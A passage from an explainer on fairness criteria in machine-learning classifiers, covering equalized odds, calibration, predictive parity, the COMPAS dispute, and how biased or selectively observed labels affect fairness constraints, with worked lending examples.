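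Cruz and Hardt's result probably depends on having good scores. Gradient boosting on hundreds of thousands of records may come close to η, in which case adjustment should do well in theory. Adjustment also matched the other methods on the medical survey, but that had only about 49,000 records, and the confidence intervals were wide. Tang and Zhang compared methods using logistic regression on several real datasets. They found that adjusting yes/no answers gave the smallest violation of equalized odds but not the lowest error rate, which is consistent with their theorem. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and their result doesn't help a lender that isn't allowed to use race in its decisions, because their thresholds differ by group.

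### Evidence from 2026

Recent work has mostly tested criteria other than equalized odds. Sharma and colleagues' soft-label method, for example, doesn't cover it. They use one part of the data to estimate the thresholds and another to estimate the errors and the gap. On real datasets, their estimate of the lowest possible error rate was generally below the rates other methods achieved, as it should be. For the Adult dataset, the soft labels came from a logistic regression, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how accurate that model's probabilities are. A comparable estimate for equalized odds would have to handle two multipliers and cases where fixed thresholds don't work.

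Sakata and Fukuchi want a lender to be able to change the tolerance after training without losing accuracy. Their example is a company that has released a large language model and then faces stricter rules, but retraining would be too expensive. Their method trains a neural network to place people's estimated probabilities close to the thresholds that would give exact fairness, then adjusts the thresholds as usual. They tested it only for demographic parity and name equalized odds as future work.

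They score each method by the area its trade-off curve covers, where larger is better:

| Dataset | Type | Plain adjustment | Sakata and Fukuchi | Best method that needs retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | faces | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 |
| UTKFace | faces | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.888 |
| Adult | census | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | court records | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.841 |

Plain adjustment did worse on all four datasets, which seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt. But on Adult and COMPAS, the difference between the first two methods is smaller than the variation between runs. The clearest improvement is on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Scores from images are probably further from η than scores from large tables, which would leave more room to improve on adjustment. Whether the same holds for equalized odds is not yet known.

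Zhang and colleagues tested equalized odds and demographic parity. With more than two labels, equalized odds requires that, among people with the same true label, each prediction be equally common in every group. Four labels give twelve rates to match, compared with two rates for two labels. They compared their methods with others on four datasets, three of which had at least four labels, and none of the classifiers used group membership to make predictions. Enforcing fairness usually reduced accuracy. Their own methods, one based on training and the other on adjustment, generally lost less accuracy than the alternatives, which included FairBatch, a resampling method that changes the mix of groups during training.

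The exception was Adult, the only dataset with a yes/no label, where accuracy rose under equalized odds, especially for methods that apply the constraint during training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to removing bias from the model. Cruz and Hardt also found that some fairness-trained models were more accurate on new data than ordinary gradient boosting, possibly because the fairness methods used far more computing time.

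A constraint can't raise the accuracy of the best possible classifier, because an unconstrained lender could always choose the fair classifier. If measured accuracy rises, the original model was not the best possible, unless its training labels were biased and the test labels were not. The Adult models were logistic regressions, which can't represent every pattern in the data, so the constraint may have led training to a model that happened to predict better.

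## Can predictions also be equally reliable in each group?

When a classifier approves a loan applicant, the loan officer wants to know how likely that applicant is to repay. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of approved applicants who repay. When base rates differ, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds almost always has different PPVs in the two groups.

Classifier M from the lending example shows why. It approves 75% of repayers and 25% of defaulters in both groups. In group 1, it approves 45 repayers and 10 defaulters, for a PPV of 82%. In group 0, where fewer people repay, it approves 30 repayers and 15 defaulters, for a PPV of 67%. Approved applicants in group 0 are therefore almost twice as likely to default as approved applicants in group 1.

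### The identity behind the conflict

In a group with base rate π, true positives make up π × TPR of the group and false positives make up (1 − π) × FPR. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV) / PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for the FPR gives

FPR = π / (1 − π) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to show that a classifier with equal PPVs can't also have equal error rates when base rates differ. Written in terms of odds, it is Bayes' rule with the prediction as the only feature:

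PPV / (1 − PPV) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

Under equalized odds, TPR / FPR is the same in both groups, so the odds of repayment among approved applicants differ between the groups by the same factor as the base-rate odds. For classifier M, the base-rate odds are 1.5 and 0.67, and the odds among approved applicants are 4.5 and 2, so both pairs differ by a factor of 2.25.

There are a few exceptions. A perfect predictor has a PPV of 100% in every group. A classifier that approves only some of the repayers and no defaulters does too, so equal TPR, FPR and PPV don't require perfect prediction. But this classifier's refusals aren't equally reliable, because the refused applicants include a larger share of repayers in the group with the higher base rate. The remaining exceptions are degenerate. A classifier that approves nobody has no PPV, and one that approves only defaulters has a PPV of zero.

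In the base-rate example, where 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 repay, the unconstrained optimum has PPVs of 84.1% in group 1 and 77.4% in group 0. Equalized odds changes these to 88.8% and 66.5%, so about one approved applicant in nine defaults in group 1, compared with one in three in group 0. The gap in the false omission rate (FOR), the share of refused applicants who would have repaid, also widens, because the rate rises from 15.9% to 21.3% in group 1 and falls from 9.0% to 6.3% in group 0.

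The predictability example, in which both base rates are 50%, has no such conflict. The unconstrained classifier has PPVs of 84.1% and 69.1% in the two groups, and equalized odds makes both 69.1%.

### The theorem for calibrated scores

Many systems report a probability and leave the decision to someone else. Such a score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7, 70% have a positive label, and likewise for every other score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions:

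- the score is calibrated within each group;
- people with a positive label have the same average score in both groups;
- people with a negative label have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the features allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. Let u be the average score of people with a negative label and v the average score of people with a positive label, which the last two conditions make common to both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − π)u + πv = π, or

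(1 − π) × u = π × (1 − v).

If the base rates differ, v cannot be below 1, because u / (1 − v) would then have to equal the base-rate odds of both groups. So v must be 1 and u must be 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, both groups give the same equation, which has many solutions. The simplest gives everyone the base rate as a score, which satisfies all three fairness conditions but is useless for telling people apart.

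In the base-rate example, the probability η is calibrated in both groups. Repayers average an η of 0.78 in group 1 and 0.59 in group 0, and defaulters average 0.22 and 0.10. No recalculated score can close both gaps and stay calibrated.

Smola and Smola prove a version that doesn't need the scores to be true probabilities, as long as a given score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups. If the scores of people with the same label also have the same distribution in both groups, and the base rates differ, the score must determine the label exactly.

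Calibration doesn't guarantee equal PPVs, as Chouldechova points out. A group's PPV is the average of η over its members above the threshold, so it depends on how far above the threshold they are. This is why the PPVs in the base-rate example differ (84.1% and 77.4%) even though η is calibrated.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Northpointe responded to ProPublica's *Machine Bias* with a paper defending the score as equally predictive for both races. Northpointe also called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different scores. ProPublica acknowledged that about 60% of the defendants rated higher-risk in each race were later arrested, but stood by its finding that the error rates differed by race.

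Both sets of figures come from the same counts. The black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly labelled higher risk are 45% of the black defendants who did not re-offend, but 37% of the 2,174 with that label. For white defendants, the corresponding shares are 23% and 41%. The identity connects them:

| | Base-rate odds | TPR / FPR | Odds of re-offending, if higher risk | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.06 | 1.61 | 1.70 | 63% |
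| White defendants | 0.65 | 2.23 | 1.45 | 59% |

A higher-risk label was weaker evidence about a black defendant, but the higher base rate slightly more than made up for it.

The two kinds of rate are easy to confuse, and ProPublica did so twice while defending its analysis. Its reply stated that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", compared with 23% of white ones. The correct figures are 37% for black higher-risk defendants and 41% for white ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* took the larger TPR / FPR ratio for white defendants to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to re-offend than a black one. In ProPublica's own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores re-offended, compared with 63% of black ones.

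Even if COMPAS had its overall PPV (61%) and TPR (63%) for both races, different base rates would still make its FPR 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. If it instead had its overall TPR and FPR for both races, the PPVs would be 67% and 56%, respectively. Northpointe was therefore right that different base rates produce unequal error rates when a label is equally predictive. Whether a court should prefer equal PPVs is a separate, moral question.

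Part of the dispute was over the cutoff between lower and higher risk, which critics wanted to set at 7 instead of 4. Chouldechova found approximately equal PPVs at every cutoff from 4 upwards, and unequal error rates across the whole range. She also worked out how the unequal error rates affect defendants if a higher-risk label leads to a harsher penalty. Among people who would not re-offend, the average penalty differs between the races by the extra penalty times the gap in FPRs. If the label added 12 months, black defendants in this group would serve about 2.6 months more than white defendants on average.

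In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel also rejected ProPublica's conclusion and reported that COMPAS was well calibrated. But the PPVs in ProPublica's file are too high for both races because of the surplus re-offenders that Barenstein found. If COMPAS labelled those people higher risk as often as it did other re-offenders, removing them would reduce the overall PPV from 61% to about 52%.

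### Keeping calibration and equalising one error rate

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked how much of equalized odds a calibrated score can keep. They generalise the error rates to scores. The generalised FPR is the average score of people with a negative label, and the generalised FNR is 1 minus the average score of people with a positive label. For a calibrated score, the equation from the proof above becomes

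generalised FNR = (1 − π) / π × generalised FPR.

On a plot of the two rates, each group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line through the origin, with a slope that depends on the group's base rate. If the base rates differ, the lines meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect. A lender can still choose a point on each line to equalize one of the rates, or one weighted sum of the two, across groups. Pleiss and colleagues prove that equalizing two different weighted sums also requires perfect prediction.

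To match one rate, they make the score less informative for the group with the lower rate. With probability α, a person in that group receives the group's base rate as a score, and otherwise the original score. The new score remains calibrated, because people chosen at random have a positive label as often as the group as a whole. The required probability is

α = (other group's rate − this group's rate) / (this group's base-rate score's rate − this group's rate).

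In the base-rate example, the generalised FNR is 22% in group 1 and 41% in group 0. Matching them requires α = 67%, so two thirds of group 1 would get a score of 50% whatever their features. The gap in generalised FPRs would grow from 12 to 31 percentage points. Matching the FPRs instead is impossible, because group 1's rate is 22.5% and group 0's would be only 20% even if everyone in group 0 received the base rate as a score.

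Pleiss and colleagues found the same obstacle on real data. They could not equalise the generalised FPR of COMPAS between black and white defendants while keeping the score calibrated, because the white defendants' score would have had to be worse than an uninformative one. On the Adult dataset, they equalised the generalised FNR between men and women, but the FPR gap grew. The method did little harm only on a heart disease dataset, where the weighted sum they chose was already nearly equal for middle-aged and older patients.

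They are unenthusiastic about the method because it helps nobody in the worse-predicted group and withholds information from people at random. But no other calibrated score meets the same constraint with fewer errors. They advise practitioners to choose between calibration and equal error rates.

### When the base rates are close

When base rates differ only slightly, the conflict is small. With the TPR of 75.5% and FPR of 9.5% from the base-rate example, base rates of 50% and 45% give PPVs of 88.8% and 86.7%, a difference a lender might accept. Kleinberg and colleagues prove an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

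Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that this leaves more room than people usually assume. They counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV for two groups that are arithmetically possible, rounding each rate to a whole percentage point. If each rate may differ by up to 5 points between the groups, many combinations remain as long as the base rates are less than 20 points apart. They also derived a formula for a similar problem, with overall accuracy in place of PPV. If γ is the tolerance and g is the gap in base rates, the share of all pairs of FPR and FNR that can satisfy the limits is

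4γ/g − 4γ²/g².

With γ = 0.05 and g = 0.20, it is 75%. But some of these pairs describe classifiers no better than a coin toss, and the others are counted whether or not any classifier using the available features can achieve them.

Suppose the base rates are 50% and 30%, with the same feature as in the base-rate example. The unconstrained optimum has an error rate of 14.9%, and exact equalized odds raises it to 15.4%. A classifier can keep the gaps in TPR, FPR and PPV all within 5 points, with PPVs of about 86% and 81%, but the lowest possible error rate is then about 16.3%. That increase over the unconstrained optimum is nearly three times the increase from exact equalized odds. Keeping all three gaps this small also requires the lender to deliberately make worse decisions about group 1.

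Bell and colleagues also tested five real datasets. For each, an optimiser searched for a set of people to select that would satisfy the limits on all three rates, with 30% of the selections being mistakes. It succeeded for any number of selections when predicting employment by sex, where the base rates are 44% and 49%. It failed for a Ukrainian language test, where 4% of girls and 11% of boys had a positive label. The six-point gap is large there because the identity depends on odds, which differ by a factor of 2.7, more than for base rates of 50% and 30%. The optimiser had access to the labels, so its successes don't show that a trained model could do the same.

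Smola and Smola approach the question from the other side. They take a calibrated score and require it to pass m well-chosen tests, each comparing the groups' scores among people with the same label. The average distance between score and label is then at most

1 / (√(m + 1) × gap in base rates).

The more tests the score passes, the closer it must be to perfect, but the bound is loose. With base rates 30 points apart, it guarantees an average distance below 0.1 only when the score passes about 1,100 tests.

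### The best classifier with equal predictive values

A lender could require equal PPVs instead of equal error rates. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) prove in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* that the most accurate classifier with equal PPVs uses one threshold per group if the lowest group PPV under the unconstrained optimum is at least as high as the highest base rate. The base-rate example meets this condition because its lowest PPV is 77.4% and its highest base rate is 50%.

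| Requirement | TPR, groups 1 and 0 | FPR, groups 1 and 0 | PPV, groups 1 and 0 | FOR, groups 1 and 0 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% and 62.1% | 15.9% and 4.5% | 84.1% and 77.4% | 15.9% and 9.0% | 13.5% |
| Equalized odds | 75.5% and 75.5% | 9.5% and 9.5% | 88.8% and 66.5% | 21.3% and 6.3% | 14.8% |
| Equal PPV | 86.2% and 53.7% | 18.1% and 2.8% | 82.6% and 82.6% | 14.4% and 10.7% | 13.7% |
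| Equal PPV and FOR | 90.5% and 51.3% | 24.5% and 3.5% | 78.7% and 78.7% | 11.2% and 11.2% | 14.8% |

Requiring equal PPV lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.2 for equalized odds. But it moves the probability thresholds in the opposite direction, to 0.46 in group 1 and 0.61 in group 0. The lender becomes stricter with group 0, which has fewer repayers, and the TPR gap grows from 22 to 33 points.

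The condition can fail when one group is small and very likely to repay. Suppose 90% of a minority repays, while the majority's PPV is 70%. Any threshold on η gives the minority a PPV of at least 90%. To equalize PPV, the lender must either reject many good majority applicants or lower the minority's PPV by rejecting its best applicants. If the majority is large enough, rejecting the minority's best applicants causes fewer errors. Zeng and colleagues recommend a different fairness criterion in such cases.

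Requiring equal false omission rates (FORs) as well makes refusals equally reliable. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives an exact algorithm for finding the best classifier of this kind when a calibrated score takes finitely many values. As with equalized odds, the algorithm finds the pairs of values each group can reach and searches the edge of the overlap. The best classifier usually needs randomised decisions in at least one group. In the base-rate example, group 0 needs them, and the loss of accuracy is the same as under equalized odds.

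Their method reduced accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8% on American credit scores for white and black borrowers, and from 81.9% to 81.7% on predicting income in California, with sex as the group. They can also search for the classifier that comes closest to equalized odds while keeping both predictive values equal, and they report that its accuracy is often close to the best available. With many groups, the overlap may be empty, so that no classifier can make both approvals and refusals equally reliable without giving everyone in some group the same decision.

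## What happens when the recorded labels are biased?

Base rates, TPRs, FPRs and accuracy costs depend on the recorded label, which may differ from the truth. In the COMPAS data, the label is an arrest, which depends on where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. In a hiring dataset, it may be a former manager's opinion. Tang and Zhang point out that comparing error rates among people with the same label makes sense only if the label is unbiased, and they assume that it is. If the records contain more mistakes about one group, a classifier can satisfy equalized odds for the recorded labels but violate it for the true ones. The measured accuracy cost can also be too large, or even have the wrong sign.

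### An example with mislabelled repayers

In the base-rate example, x averages +1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters. If both groups instead had a true base rate of 50%, the most accurate classifier would approve everyone with x above 0 and would already satisfy equalized odds.

Suppose the payment records wrongly list a random 30% of group 0's repayers as defaulters. The recorded base rate in group 0 falls to 35%. An applicant from this group with a true chance η of repaying has a 0.7η chance of being recorded as a repayer, which exceeds 1/2 only if η exceeds 0.714. A lender that trusts the records therefore raises the cutoff for x in group 0 from 0 to 0.458.

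| Classifier | TPR, groups 1 and 0 | True FPR, groups 1 and 0 | Recorded FPR, groups 1 and 0 | Recorded error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on the recorded labels | 84.1% and 70.6% | 15.9% and 7.2% | 15.9% and 21.9% | 20.2% | 17.1% |
| Best under equal opportunity, recorded labels | 79.4% and 79.4% | 11.9% and 11.9% | 11.9% and 27.5% | 20.7% | 16.2% |
| Best under equalized odds, recorded labels | 78.6% and 78.6% | 26.9% and 11.4% | 26.9% and 26.9% | 24.6% | 20.3% |
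| Most accurate on the true labels | 84.1% and 84.1% | 15.9% and 15.9% | 15.9% and 31.6% | 21.0% | 15.9% |

The recorded TPR equals the true one because the mistakes affect repayers at random, so those with correct labels are representative of the rest. The recorded FPR in group 0 is too high. Of every 100 people in that group, the records list 65 as defaulters, but 15 of them repaid. The recorded rate is therefore

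(50 × true FPR + 15 × TPR) / 65.

Judged by the records, the truly best classifier makes 0.8 points more errors than the lender's. In fact it makes 1.2 points fewer.

Equal opportunity removes most of the harm caused by the biased labels. Accuracy appears to fall by half a point when measured against the recorded labels, but the true error rate falls by 0.8 points. Demographic parity gives the same classifier here, because x has the same distribution in both groups.

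Equalized odds does harm here. The 15 mislabelled repayers count as defaulters, and the lender approves most of them, which inflates group 0's recorded FPR. To match that rate, the lender has to randomise some of its decisions in group 1 and so approve more real defaulters there. The recorded rates are then identical, but a real defaulter in group 1 is more than twice as likely to get a loan as one in group 0. The true error rate is 3.2 percentage points higher than with no constraint.

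A lender that knew the share of mislabelled repayers could solve the formula above for the true FPR and equalise that instead. The corrected constraint is still linear in the approval probabilities, so the usual methods for finding the fair optimum would work.

### When a constraint recovers the true optimum

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked when training under a fairness constraint on biased data produces the classifier that is most accurate on the true population. They assume that the data on group 1 are sound and that group 0's data suffer from one or both of two biases:

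- under-representation, in which a repayer from group 0 stays in the data only with probability β₁, and a defaulter with probability β₀;
- label bias, in which the records list each remaining repayer from group 0 as a defaulter with probability ν.

They also make strong assumptions about the true population. The best classifier approves the same share of each group, and each person's true label differs from its prediction with the same probability, e, whatever their features. Everyone's chance of repaying is therefore either 1 − e or e, and the base rates are equal. With r for group 0's share of the population, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

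(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)β₁(1 − 2ν) − eβ₀] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)β₀ − eβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first condition is that, when the two groups are pooled, recorded repayers outnumber recorded defaulters among the people the best classifier would approve. The second is that the reverse holds among the people it would refuse.

Pooling makes the constraint useful. Suppose the groups are the same size, e is 20% and nobody is missing from the data. Without a constraint, the lender refuses everyone in group 0 once more than 37.5% of its repayers are mislabelled. Under equal opportunity, refusing everyone in group 0 would mean refusing every repayer in group 1 too, which would produce many errors on group 1's sound data. The lender therefore keeps the right classifier until the mislabelled share reaches 75%. If group 0 makes up at most a third of the population and e is below 25%, equal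 opportunity leads the lender to the right classifier for any β₁ and β₀ above zero and any ν below 1.

Equalized odds succeeds under the same conditions if under-representation is the only bias. Removing repayers or defaulters at random changes the base rate but not the TPR or FPR, so the best classifier still satisfies the constraint on the biased data. Equalized odds fails under label bias, as in the example above, because the mislabelled repayers raise the best classifier's recorded FPR for group 0, and it no longer satisfies the constraint.

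Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity is inadequate under both biases. This is true of under-representation, which changes the mix of applicants, but not of label bias alone. Changing labels doesn't change who applies, so the best classifier still approves equal shares of each group. When no applicants are missing, the conditions for demographic parity are the same as those for equal opportunity.

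Another method gives group 0's recorded repayers extra weight until the recorded base rates match. In the worked example, a weight of 1.86 restores the cutoff of 0 exactly. The method can fail when both biases are present. Suppose 100 of 400 people in group 0 repay, but half of the repayers are recorded as defaulters and two thirds of the true defaulters are missing from the data. The data then contain 50 recorded repayers among 200 people. The recorded base rate is still 25%, so the method adds no weight, even though half of the repayers have the wrong label.

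Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show that the two conditions for equal opportunity are necessary as well as sufficient. The conditions remain sufficient if e varies between people, as long as it stays below some limit under 1/2 (which replaces e in the formulas) and the base rates are equal. Their method rests on a formula for the recorded chance of repaying in group 0,

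(1 − ν)η / ((1 − c)η + c), where c = β₀ / β₁.

This always rises with η, so the bias moves the threshold but doesn't change the order in which the lender ranks applicants within a group.

Exact recovery requires that there be no borderline applicants. The worked example does have them, since η takes every value between 0 and 1, and equal opportunity puts the cutoff at 0.178 in both groups instead of 0. For general populations, Sharma and Deshpande either let the classifier abstain on a small share of cases, with a penalty for abstaining, or require the best classifier to be fair and robust.

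### Is the accuracy cost an artefact of measurement?

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, argue that much of the supposed conflict between fairness and accuracy comes from testing classifiers on labels with the same bias as the training data. Most real datasets don't come with unbiased labels, so the researchers simulated them. In one experiment they generated all the data. In another, they treated the COMPAS labels as the truth, selected a subsample in which both groups had the same base rate, and added label bias.

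The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate on the biased labels, but on the unbiased labels they were more accurate than an ordinary classifier. Their advantage grew with the amount of bias. The *ABCFair* (2024) benchmark found the same reversal on a school performance dataset that has both kinds of label.

The result depends on the assumption that the true base rates are equal. When Wick and colleagues kept the original COMPAS base rates, fairness reduced accuracy until they had added enough label bias, and then improved it. They used demographic parity as the fairness criterion and left error-rate criteria to future work. The worked example suggests that their conclusion would not hold for equalized odds, which lowers true accuracy in that example even though the true base rates are equal.

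They also simulated selection bias by making positive examples from one group rarer in the training data. Two of the three fair classifiers then overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examines these experiments, found that reweighting the records corrected selection bias but not label bias. This finding is less favourable than Blum and Stangl's theorem, which assumes that everyone's chance of repaying is either 1 − e or e.

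Dutta and colleagues instead assume that the labels are correct and that the features are a distorted measure of something like true ability. They prove that when one group is harder to predict, there is always an "ideal" distribution of its features on which a classifier satisfying equal opportunity is also the most accurate.

In the paper's numerical example, positives have a mean exam score of 4 in both groups, while negatives have a mean of 0 in group 1 and 1 in group 0. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 among the positives and among the negatives in each group. If positives and negatives are equally common, the most accurate cutoffs are 2 for group 1 and 2.5 for group 0 (the paper misprints the second as 1.5). Lowering group 0's cutoff to 2 equalises the TPRs but raises that group's error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%. If group 0's negatives also had a mean of 0, the same change would lower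 its error rate from 3.7% to 2.3%.

The measured loss of accuracy may still be real, because an ideal distribution exists whether or not anything distorted the observed one. Dutta and colleagues also note that the ideal distribution isn't unique. If the labels are correct, a lender that uses the lower cutoff will make more mistakes, because it has to decide with the scores it has. The classifier in their example also violates equalized odds on the observed data, with false positive rates of 2.3% and 15.9% in the two groups.

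*Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) shows that when the features are noisy, equalized odds can greatly reduce the accuracy of a classifier that doesn't see group membership. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, half of each group is positive, and the only feature is a yes/no signal of the label. If the signal is wrong for 5% of people in both groups, the best classifier follows it, satisfies equalized odds and has an error rate of 5%. If the signal is instead always right for one group and wrong for 10% of the other, the unconstrained error rate is still 5%, but equalized odds raises it to 50%, because a classifier that can't tell the groups apart has to ignore the signal. The best fair classifier that does see group membership would have an error rate of 10%.

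### Testing for label bias

We can't tell from the recorded labels alone whether these results apply. A recorded base rate of 35% could be correct, or the true rate could be 50% with 30% of repayers mislabelled. One possible sign of mislabelling is a ceiling on the recorded probabilities. In the worked example, no member of group 0 has a recorded chance of repaying above 70%, however high their x. But the same ceiling would appear if the labels were right and the features could not identify anyone who was sure to repay.

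The assumption that true base rates are equal needs outside evidence. Blum and Stangl cite crimes for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups although the groups offend at similar rates. Testing the assumption that mistakes are random among repayers requires an audit, in which an auditor establishes the true label for a random sample from each group. In the worked example, an audit of 300 recorded defaulters from group 0 would find that about 23% had repaid, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The auditor would also have to compare the mistakes across values of x to test whether they are random.

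The opposite mistake, recording defaulters as repayers, would distort the TPR. According to a formula from Sharma and Deshpande, the recorded TPR is an average of the true TPR and FPR, weighted by the shares of recorded repayers who did and did not repay. If a fifth of group 0's recorded repayers actually defaulted, a classifier with a true TPR of 80% and a true FPR of 20% would have a recorded TPR of 68%. Equal opportunity would then also equalize the wrong rates.

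Recent work on biased labels often avoids equalized odds or corrects the labels first. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) uses demographic parity because that criterion doesn't require true labels. Before training a classifier, *GFLC* (2025) corrects labels whose error rates differ between groups.

Fairness methods that assume the recorded labels are correct may achieve little when those labels are biased. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) reports tests on UTKFace, a set of face photographs. When label bias rose from 0.2 to 0.4, ordinary training's accuracy fell from 85% to 77%, and its fairness gap (listed as "EO") rose from 0.09 to 0.29. At the higher level, the four existing alternatives in the comparison, including the resampling method FairBatch, had gaps of 0.29 to 0.30.

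### Selective labels

Sometimes the recorded labels are correct but exist only for people an earlier decision-maker accepted. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them.

Missing outcomes can make a fair classifier look unfair. For the two groups in the worked example, suppose the labels are correct and the lender used to approve members of group 1 with x above −1 but members of group 0 only with x above 0.5. It is now considering a new classifier that approves everyone with x above 1.

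| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True TPR | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| TPR among past borrowers | 51.2% | 72.3% |
| True FPR | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| FPR among past borrowers | 4.6% | 34.1% |

The new classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly, but it seems to favour group 0 because that group's past borrowers all had high values of x. If the lender raised group 0's cutoff until the measured TPRs matched, the group's true TPR would fall to 35%, hurting the group that the old policy had already treated more strictly.

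Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove more generally that, under certain conditions, a classifier adjusted for fairness on such data remains unfair to the same groups that the earlier decisions harmed. They also show how reweighting can correct the measured rates when suitable benchmark data on the target population exist.

Weights can't supply outcomes for a kind of applicant the lender always refused. In the example, no member of group 0 with x below 0.5 has a label, so any estimate for them is an extrapolation. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections for sample selection often fail even if the data include everything the earlier decision-makers knew. If loan officers also relied on interview impressions that aren't in the data, the approved applicants may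 have been better risks than refused applicants with the same x. The estimates of η would then be wrong too.

A lender could test these assumptions by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though some of them would default. Courts can't ethically release defendants at random for an experiment, but some assign judges almost at random, and judges differ in how many defendants they release. Researchers have used this variation in New York City to estimate outcomes that can't be observed when defendants are detained. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for estimating how a proposed system would perform, using data collected under the system it would replace. Ben-Michael and colleagues demonstrated these methods in a criminal justice setting.

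## Do equal error rates make a classifier fair?

People disagree about whether fairness requires equal error rates, even when every recorded label is correct. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial risk assessment tools to have equal error rates across groups, but that requirement never became law.

### Who should bear the cost of uncertainty?

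Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds by looking at who pays when a lender predicts badly. Their argument has four premises:

1. If a lender predicts a group badly, it turns away many members who would repay, so these people bear much of the cost.
2. If the group is small, better predictions would earn the lender little, so it has little reason to improve them.
3. Under equalized odds, bad predictions about one group limit the lender's accuracy in every group, however small the badly predicted group is.
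4. The lender can reduce the uncertainty by collecting better data, and the applicants usually can't.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" concludes that the lender should bear the "burden of uncertainty". Equal opportunity gives the lender a weaker incentive than equalized odds does to predict well for every group, because a badly predicted group then costs it roughly in proportion to the group's size.

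In practice, applicants still bear some of the loss, as non-defaulters of every race did in Hardt and colleagues' own credit study. The fourth premise also requires that better data exist. A lender that can't find any can still comply by making its predictions about the other group worse. The argument is therefore more persuasive when a lender has neglected a group whose defaults it could easily learn to predict than when the error rates differ because the base rates do.

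### Error rates as a warning sign

Hellman (2020), a law professor, argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration and error rates serve different purposes. Calibration concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score. She considers it a poor measure of fairness because fairness usually concerns how people act rather than what they believe. Error rates show how often the score misclassifies people who behave the same way, which bears on whether and how a judge should use the score.

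*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives a reason to think calibration matters for action too. Suppose a risk score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for black defendants, and judges who don't know this detain everyone with an 8. Black defendants with that score have a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for white defendants. The effect is the same as openly applying a stricter threshold to black defendants.

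But calibrated scores can still be seriously unfair. In redlining, a bank scores people by neighbourhood and ignores their incomes and credit histories, which lets it turn away creditworthy minority applicants. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* points out that such scores can be calibrated. If 45 of 100 applicants from a mostly minority neighbourhood would repay, a score of 45% for all of them is calibrated, and a bank with a threshold of 50% refuses them all. The TPR in that neighbourhood is zero, so a comparison of error rates would probably expose the practice.

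Hellman treats unequal error rates as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the algorithm compounds an earlier injustice, not as unfair in themselves. Her measure is the ratio of the FPR to the FNR, which is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants in ProPublica's figures. Equalized odds guarantees equal ratios, but the ratios can also be equal when the error rates differ. In the predictability example, the ratio is 1 in both groups, although group 0's error rates are almost twice group 1's.

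The ratio can also differ between groups when nothing is wrong with the data. In the base-rate example, it is 1 in group 1 and 0.12 in group 0, even though every label is correct and the lender makes the best possible predictions. An investigator would have to find out why the base rates differ. If the cause is past injustice, Hellman's worry about compounding it still applies.

She proposes making the algorithm more accurate rather than equalising its error rates directly. Housing instability, for example, might predict re-offending better among white defendants than among black defendants. An algorithm that used race only to decide when to consider housing would then be more accurate. She argues that US law is less of an obstacle to this than designers assume.

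### Equal treatment for equal risk

The main argument against the constraint starts from the individual decision:

1. Whether to approve an applicant should depend on the chance of repayment and on the cost of each kind of mistake.
2. If mistakes cost the same in both groups, the same probability threshold is right for everyone.
3. A common threshold usually produces unequal error rates, because the groups' risk distributions differ.
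4. Equalising the error rates therefore means treating people with the same risk differently.

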